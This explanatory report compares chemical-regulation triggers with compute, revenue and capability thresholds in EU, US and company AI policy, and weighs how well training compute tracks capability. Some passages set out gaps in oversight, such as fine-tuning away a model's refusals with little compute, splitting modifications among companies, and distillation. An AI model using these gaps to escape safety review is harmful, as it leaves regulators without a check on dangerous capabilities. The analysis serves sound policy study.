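Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States normally has to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a "premanufacture notice". EPA then has 90 days to review the chemical. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review.

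The exemption began in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kilograms. EPA (1995) raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms to reduce paperwork for itself and industry, and to get lower-risk chemicals onto the market sooner.

EPA also screens each low-volume notice for hazard, and it refuses the exemption if the substance may cause serious health effects or significant environmental damage. A new chemical therefore needs the full review if its volume is high *or* if the screening raises a concern, which makes this an either-trigger rule. The screening is weak because EPA has 30 days and cannot order new toxicity tests as part of the exemption. It therefore relies on the company's existing data and on what it knows about similar chemicals.

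The current rules, in eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*, compensate for some of that weakness:

- EPA assumes production of the full 10,000 kilograms unless the company commits itself to a lower limit.
- If the company does not know how much of the substance workers will be exposed to, EPA generally uses estimates above the highest likely exposure.
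- The company has to keep to the sites, uses and safety controls described in its notice, with limited exceptions.
- When a second company applies for the same substance, EPA considers the combined volume of both.

The last rule deals with the problem of small registrations that add up, which REACH leaves open.

EPA's 1995 rule also created an exemption based on exposure, with no limit on volume. To qualify, a company has to show, among other things, that consumers will not breathe in the substance or get it on their skin, and that people will get no more than 1 milligram of it a year from drinking water. A company that makes 500 tonnes in closed equipment could qualify even though one that sells 11 tonnes in a spray could not. Assessing exposure directly is more accurate than using volume as a proxy, but the applicant needs detailed information about every stage from manufacture to disposal.

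EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) tightened both exemptions from 17 January 2025. PFAS can no longer qualify, and persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals can't either if EPA expects releases to the environment and potentially unreasonable exposure. A PBT chemical that stays in sealed semiconductor equipment may still get an exemption.

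For PFAS, the trigger is molecular structure. A substance is excluded if it, or something it is likely to break down into, contains any of three arrangements of carbon and fluorine. Structure is more closely related to hazard than quantity is, and it is almost as easy to use because a chemist can check it on paper. The definition leaves out molecules with a single fluorinated carbon, which are less likely to persist. It includes fluorinated polymers, whereas REACH exempts polymers from registration.

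EPA excluded PFAS because it lacked data on most of them and did not expect to be able to judge them in 30 days. It stressed that the exclusion was not a finding that all PFAS are dangerous. Since April 2021 it had reviewed eight low-volume notices for PFAS and found all eight ineligible. The sample is small, and EPA had already announced that approvals would be unlikely, but the result supports the claim that the short review was achieving little for these substances.

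Industry saw the exclusion as a false alarm. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, objected to an "unnecessary hurdle" in a statement published by Indian Chemical News (*ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule*, 2024). Other critics told EPA that PFAS vary too much to treat as one group. EPA agreed that it should generally assess their risks individually or in smaller groups, and said the full review would do so. It estimated the extra cost at about $61,000 per notice. A company with a harmless PFAS loses money and time but can still get its product approved, so this false alarm does less damage than one under a general restriction like the EU's proposal.

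The exclusion does not cancel exemptions that EPA granted earlier, although companies had voluntarily given up 56 of them by April 2024. A company with an old exemption can therefore keep making several tonnes of a PFAS a year, while a newcomer needs the full review to make a few kilograms of a new one. The EU's rules before REACH made a similar distinction by date.

These rules were still in force in mid-July 2026. *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) lists the changes that EPA plans under the Act, and none concerns the exemption. Congress could still act, and a Senate committee released a draft bill in February 2026 that seems intended to speed up reviews of new chemicals, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

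Slow reviews matter more than they used to. Before 2025, a company could start production if EPA had not responded within 30 days, so a delay could let an unexamined chemical onto the market. Now the company has to wait for approval, so a delay keeps harmless chemicals off the market as well as harmful ones. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that EPA has been missing the 30-day deadline this year. On 1 June, EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions of all kinds for new chemicals and new uses.

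### What someone has to know beforehand

Each of these laws depends on somebody already having certain information. They differ most in what happens when nobody has it:

| Law | Information needed | If nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III | Hazard class of each substance on site, and the amount | An unclassified substance normally adds nothing to the sum |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Which chemicals can serve as weapons or ingredients for them | No declaration under the schedules, though large plants are still open to inspection |
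| US low-volume exemption | Enough about hazard and exposure to rule out unreasonable risk | EPA has to refuse the exemption |
| REACH and CLP | Tonnage for the data duties, hazard for most of the controls | Whether a company has to test depends mainly on tonnage |

Seveso III is less exposed to missing data than the table suggests. It mostly covers fire, explosion and sudden poisoning, which are among the easiest hazards to test for. At one tonne a year, which is below most of the Seveso quantities, REACH normally requires tests for flammability and for harm from a single swallowed dose. Seveso III also has a cautious default for some gaps in the data. If a substance is in category 3 for acute toxicity when swallowed, and there isn't enough data to classify its toxicity by inhalation or skin contact, it counts as H2.

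The Chemical Weapons Convention is weakest against new agents. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The treaty bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but sites have to make Schedule 1 or 2 declarations only for chemicals on those lists.

The US exemption puts the burden of missing information on the applicant, because EPA must conclude that the substance *will not* present an unreasonable risk. But EPA can base that conclusion on predictions, so the exemption does not screen out hazards that the predictions miss.

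REACH and CLP together work as an either-trigger system for known hazards, but come much closer to a test-above-threshold rule for unknown ones. Both triggers miss the solvent sold at 6 tonnes a year, and the hazard trigger misses it because its tonnage is low, so the two misses are not independent.

With the invented error rates, 22% of all dangerous substances escape if authorities already know the hazards of half of them and catch every one of those, while the other half go through the test-above-threshold rule. If authorities already know the hazards of 90%, only 4.4% escape, with no change to either trigger.

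A regulator can therefore reduce the number of misses without testing everything, if it has a cheap source of information about hazards below the threshold. EPA identifies new PFAS by their molecular structure and sends them all to full review, whatever the volume. REACH uses computer predictions in its lowest tonnage band, but even a prediction of reproductive harm does not trigger a reproductive study there.

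## AI laws and company policies that use compute or capability triggers

Most AI laws with a compute threshold use it to determine which developers must look for dangerous capabilities, much as REACH uses tonnage to determine which companies must run toxicity tests. The largest AI companies also have their own policies, which use the results of capability tests to determine what safeguards a model needs. California requires large developers above a compute threshold to write and publish such a policy.

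### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model falls into the Act's higher category, described below.

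The Act defines these models by their generality and gives no number. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it could not feasibly list every capability such a model must have, so it chose a criterion that companies can check easily. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

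That much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Under the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per piece of text, such a model would be trained on about 17 trillion pieces. The Commission first proposed a tenth of that compute, 10²² FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the small models among its examples, which universities and non-profits had trained only for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

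This compute criterion gives an initial classification, but the generality of a model's capabilities can override it in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be. Classification at this level does not depend on whether a model can do harm.

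The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

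### The presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act's higher category is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed it.

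Compute therefore triggers the capability tests, and it can do so before there is a model to test. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers allocate their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep counting, because any further training it does adds to the same total.

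The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, whereas chemical law classifies a substance as a carcinogen even if other substances are more hazardous. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to change as capabilities increase, so a model can drop out of the most advanced group while remaining just as able to do harm. By contrast, a model above the compute figure of 10²⁵ FLOP stays above it however far its competitors advance.

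### How a model can leave or enter the category

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or a forecast of them. The duties continue while the European Commission considers the case and end if it accepts the arguments. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts later change substantially.

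Here the duty applies unless the provider shows that the capability is absent, whereas under the test-above-threshold rule in the earlier calculation, a duty applies only if the test finds a hazard. A weak or missing test leaves the duty in place, so fewer dangerous models should avoid it, but it will also apply to more harmless ones.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with good safeguards still counts as posing systemic risks, so it stays in the category and its provider must keep assessing and reducing those risks. Chemical law similarly classifies a substance as toxic even if its owner keeps it in a sealed glovebox.

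The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The list, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute, and the types of input and output. The Commission's Q&A also mentions capability evaluations, scalability, access to tools and the number of users.

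The user numbers are a rough measure of exposure. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it lists the number of registered end-users as a further criterion. Neither number alone places a duty on the provider, because the Commission still has to make a decision. A provider that disagrees with the decision can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

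On paper this is close to an either-trigger rule, since high compute or high capability is enough. But the Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to evaluate high-impact capabilities, and the Commission has yet to specify them in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The guidelines say that until it does, providers have to notify it only if they pass a compute threshold. A developer with a very capable model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore has no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to discover the model itself.

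The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. It has done some preparation. Its Joint Research Centre assembled a pool of outside experts in September 2024, and the European Commission (2025) has published six of their reports on compute thresholds and ways to categorise models. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission listed the designation criteria among the tasks it had "de-prioritized" for the year.

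The EU has moved faster under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because the chatbot can search the web. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users for that function. The company must now assess risks such as harm to minors and threats to elections, and submit to independent audits. This trigger depends only on the number of users, which measures contact with the public much more directly than tonnage does.

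### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Commission did not want each of them to take on a provider's duties. Under its guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is again a compute threshold, met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

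If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold for a modifier is 2 × 10²⁵. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the threshold in this example. This default is cautious, like the one the EPA uses for production volumes.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have penalised companies for working with large models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model meets the criterion must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact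 capabilities too.

A modifier might need only a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a model to answer dangerous questions that the original developer had taught it to refuse. The one-third criterion would not cover this, but the underlying principle might, since it requires only a significant change in systemic risk. The criterion also seems to count each modifier separately. If three companies in turn each add a quarter of the original compute, none passes the threshold, although together they have added three quarters. REACH has the same gap for small importers, because it counts each importer's tonnage separately.

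### Whether 10²⁵ FLOP is out of date

The EU expected to revise the threshold. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an "initial" threshold that should change with technology and be supplemented by capability benchmarks. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission lists the threshold among the parts of the law it can change by delegated act, without the full legislative procedure.

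The official text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026 still sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect that day, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models in force, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

Pressure to change the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models has been public since at least the summer of 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about dangerous AI, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

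By February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to do so. He described the threshold as a product of 2023 and reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months.

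Whether the threshold is too low depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it is probably too low, because developers can afford far more compute than in 2023 and a model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer close to the most advanced. The case for raising it is much weaker if it is meant to identify models that can do serious harm, because a model does not become safer when more advanced ones are released.

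Better training methods may even be a reason to lower the threshold. If, hypothetically, the compute needed for a given level of capability halved every year, then after three years developers could match an old 10²⁵ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Article 51 names both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update, but they support opposite changes, because more efficient hardware brings more models above the threshold while better algorithms produce capable models below it.

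In principle, the Commission could resolve this by raising the threshold to spare ordinary models and designating any dangerous ones that fall below it. But that requires a working designation procedure, and the Commission has postponed the criteria for one. If it raises the threshold first, some models will leave the category before anyone has a practical way to bring the dangerous ones back.

### Compute and revenue in American laws

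The United States had a federal compute threshold before the EU did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the government to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Part of each report had to cover the model's capabilities, including the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model do harmful things.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower than for other models. Seveso III similarly sets lower tonnages for more toxic substances. The order used the type of training data as a rough sign of hazard. Officials can check the type of data before anyone has tested the model, much as EPA can recognise a new PFAS from its structure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main compute thresholds in American law now come from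 the states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes later fine-tuning and the compute used to train any earlier model the developer built on. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model above the threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates, counts as "large" and has heavier duties.

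The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a condition based on the cost of training. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. That would have covered some models that a plain compute threshold misses. The governor negotiated changes that brought the Act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also combines a compute condition with a revenue condition.

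| Rule | Compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or over 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | No condition |
| SB 53, basic duties | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | No condition |
| SB 53, large developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute worth over $100 million |
| RAISE Act, after the changes | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year |

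The revenue condition is meant to keep costs in proportion to what a company can afford, as the tonnage bands were for small chemical firms. It does not measure a model's capacity for harm. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has only the basic duties in California, regardless of the model's capabilities.

SB 53's heavier duties require a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. Compute and revenue therefore determine which companies must have capability thresholds, but each company decides where to set them. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

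A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but falls outside California's SB 53. California also has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate models, so officials cannot apply SB 53 to a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. From 2027 a state department will review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

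### Company policies

OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It has two capability thresholds:

- **High** means that a model could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release.
- **Critical** means that a model could open up routes to severe harm that did not exist before. The safeguards must then be in place during development as well.

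The category depends on capability and has no compute condition. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks, the first model it had launched at that level, and its system card described this as a precaution. The precaution let OpenAI apply the safeguards without first proving that the model had the capability, whereas ECHA could not list BPS on suspicion.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon. CB-2 concerns help, including to expert teams, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, even though it thought the model could significantly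 help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A company that uses a capability threshold therefore still has to make a difficult judgement about how much help is enough to cross it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both once used "effective compute" to decide when to test a model, and the test results to decide when safeguards were needed. Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods. If a new method achieves the same performance with half the operations, 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute during training, or after three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase.

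The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples and now rely mostly on releases or dates to trigger assessments. Anthropic's 2024 version still used a fourfold increase as one sign that a model needed a full assessment, and six months of accumulated improvements from other sources as another. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies on risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and also AI agents used only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

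A company can rewrite these policies much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. That lets it respond quickly when a test turns out to be poor, but it can also relax a threshold that its next model is about to reach. SB 53 allows such changes but requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification.

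## What measurements show about training compute as a trigger

A compute threshold rests on the assumptions that someone can count a model's training operations fairly accurately and that the count indicates what the model can do. Both assumptions are most reliable for the largest models and less reliable for models near or below a threshold, where a mistake is more likely to change which duties apply.

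### Counting the operations

Developers can calculate training compute either from the model's size and the amount of training text or from the hardware. The hardware method requires a figure for *utilisation*, the share of their top speed that the chips reach. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, gives a typical utilisation of 30% to 50% for large training runs.

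In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared 23 pairs of estimates from the two methods and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method could therefore be at 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the other, on the opposite side of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The study suggests that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

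Outsiders usually have less information. If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute by comparing the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch checked this method against known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

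### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch's list has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. It includes no model released after mid-2025, so the true number must now be higher. Erben and colleagues projected totals for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with ranges running from 25 to 2,007 models.

Two other forecasts cover later years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, so it probably misses some models above the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the total compute available and divides it among models of different sizes.

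| Date | Source | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Start of 2030 | Epoch AI | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Training compute is rising because developers keep spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run in three years will use about 125 times as much compute as a threshold that only the largest model passes today.

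Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can examine only a limited number. On Epoch's middle forecast, even the raised threshold will cover more than 20 models by the start of 2027.

### How closely compute tracks capability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute and how much from better methods. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

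Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance for the best models, but only 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models. Efficiency varied greatly between companies and among models from the same company. After adjusting for release date, a company's more efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much out of their compute as its less efficient ones (at the 10th). So a company could match an inefficient model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by training an efficient one with about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

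The figure for the best models is somewhat uncertain because it comes partly from GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues report that compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the top model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the reported increase seems to put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵, less than a sixtieth of that. If Epoch's estimate is closer, more of GPT-4.5's score comes from better methods and less from compute.

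A general exam is also a poor guide to specific dangers. Erben and colleagues point out that compute can help predict average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to know how well a model performs on particular tasks.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 but had probably taken less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it to be useful. Most used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new ways of post-training models to reason through problems let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.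 That figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

OpenAI used these methods on a smaller model, probably because it was under pressure from competitors and experiments on a larger one would have taken too long. Epoch also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, though they were considerably better. Some developers trained much larger models in that period, but those did not always perform best.

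Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, and this seems to have been right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 chips. GPT-5 therefore looks more like a temporary break in the link between compute and capability than the end of it, but a year-long break is long enough for a compute threshold to rank models in the wrong order.

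### The falling compute needed for a given capability

Methods improve, so each year developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Estimates of how much less depend heavily on what researchers measure. The results from Mertens and colleagues alone give three very different yearly rates (the conversion to yearly rates is approximate):

| What the researchers compared | Fall in compute | Yearly rate |
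|---|---|---|
| Typical models of early 2023 and late 2024, after adjusting for the developer | 7.5 times | about 3.5 times |
| The first model from a major developer to reach a fixed score, and the smallest one to do so later | 50 times | about 6 times |
| The same, with small developers included | nearly 8,000 times | about 60 times |

The first row measures improvements that the whole field shares. The other two also include individual companies' own techniques, and they track the most efficient model instead of a typical one. These two rows are closer to what a regulator needs to know, because a dangerous capability becomes available as soon as *one* developer can produce it with little compute.

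But the highest rate is probably a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. The fixed score was low, at 15% after correcting for guessing, and some small models may have done well on this exam without being as capable in other ways.

Suppose that a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. After three years, the compute needed is:

- at 3 times a year, 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP;
- at 6 times a year, 10²⁵ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP.

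Both are far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The second is also below the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so its developer might have no duties under those rules.

The largest models don't shrink in the meantime, because developers mostly use the savings to train more capable ones. But in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects capabilities that first appear in the most advanced models to be widely available within a year, since open models that run on a personal computer are not far behind.

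### Capabilities that come from elsewhere

**Compute at the time of use** is the first thing a count of training operations leaves out. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and generating each token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of working takes 2 × 10¹⁶. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

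Users can also let a model attempt a task repeatedly. If it breaks into a computer system on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A developer that counts FLOP before release cannot know how much compute users will use later.

Epoch combines many tests into a single capability index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Part of that gain comes from post-training, which counts towards training compute, so the difference overstates how much of the gain training compute fails to capture.

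With **distillation**, a small model can acquire some of a larger model's abilities without repeating its training. How much of the larger model's compute counts depends on the accounting rules. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion pieces of text, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger "teacher" with 500 billion parameters can help in two ways:

1. During training, the teacher makes its own prediction for every piece of text, and the small model learns to imitate it. The teacher's predictions take another 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count these, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold.
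2. The teacher writes the training texts beforehand. Erben and colleagues would not count this, because other developers could reuse the texts. The total stays at 1.2 × 10²⁴.

They would not count the compute used to train the teacher in either case. The AI Act may be stricter on the second method, since Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. But this would be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to tell whether a model wrote a data set, let alone which model.

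Training on such data can be very effective for narrow skills. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on school-level maths problems, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model improved from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original training compute. Small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason well across many subjects.

**Biological models** learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can be much smaller than a general chatbot because their task is much narrower. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion units of sequence would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch searched for biological models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none that developers had made public.

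The 10²⁵ threshold therefore appears to miss this whole group, whether or not a particular model is dangerous. Lowering it for all models would be clumsy because it would also capture a huge number of ordinary language models. A separate threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in President Biden's revoked order, fits the problem better. Someone would still have to work out which of these models can help a person do harm.

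### What outsiders can check in 2026

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the training compute of the leading closed models released in 2026. An undated summary by Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable estimates for recent models but repeats a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos.

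A calculation posted with *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, gives a total of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. It assumes that the developer used 300 megawatts of computing power for three months, at 40% utilisation, with numbers in an 8-bit format. With a 16-bit format, the chips would run at about half the speed, roughly halving the total.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has given a minimum number of chips but apparently not how long they ran. If 100,000 chips each sustained between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 60 to 180 days, the total would be between 2 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even the low end is above the thresholds in the EU and California, so outsiders can tell that those laws cover Astra without a precise figure. With the same twelvefold uncertainty, they couldn't tell whether the EU law covered a model near its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

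The lack of compute figures also makes it harder to tell whether compute still tracks capability. Researchers can't use compute estimates derived from test scores to check this, because they would be comparing the scores with themselves.

Regulators are better placed, since they can demand a developer's records. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the two methods of counting, protect whistleblowers and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The last check is weak because efficiency varies 41-fold within companies, so an outlier may simply be an efficiently trained model. Cloud providers could confirm how much computing a customer used, but regulators may need new legal powers to get that information. Finding undeclared training runs is harder still and would probably require international agreements.

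### Why regulators still use compute

Despite these faults, compute has the practical advantage of being available earlier than other measures. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before main pre-training begins that a model will exceed the threshold. A regulator can use that time to arrange experts and equipment.

Compute is also easier to verify than most facts about a model. An inspector can check the number and type of chips and the running time without seeing the training data or the model's design, which companies guard closely. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a worse model if its methods stay the same.

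The threshold also spares small developers, at least for now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to Epoch's reading of Anthropic's comments, and Epoch puts its compute at about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That suggests that 10²⁵ FLOP costs very roughly $10 million. A university group or a start-up with a few employees will rarely spend that much on one model.

This protection weakens as chips improve. Epoch finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, a training run that costs $10 million today will cost about $3 million in three years, and a fixed threshold will start to cover developers it was meant to leave out.

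## What experiments show about dangerous-capability tests as a trigger

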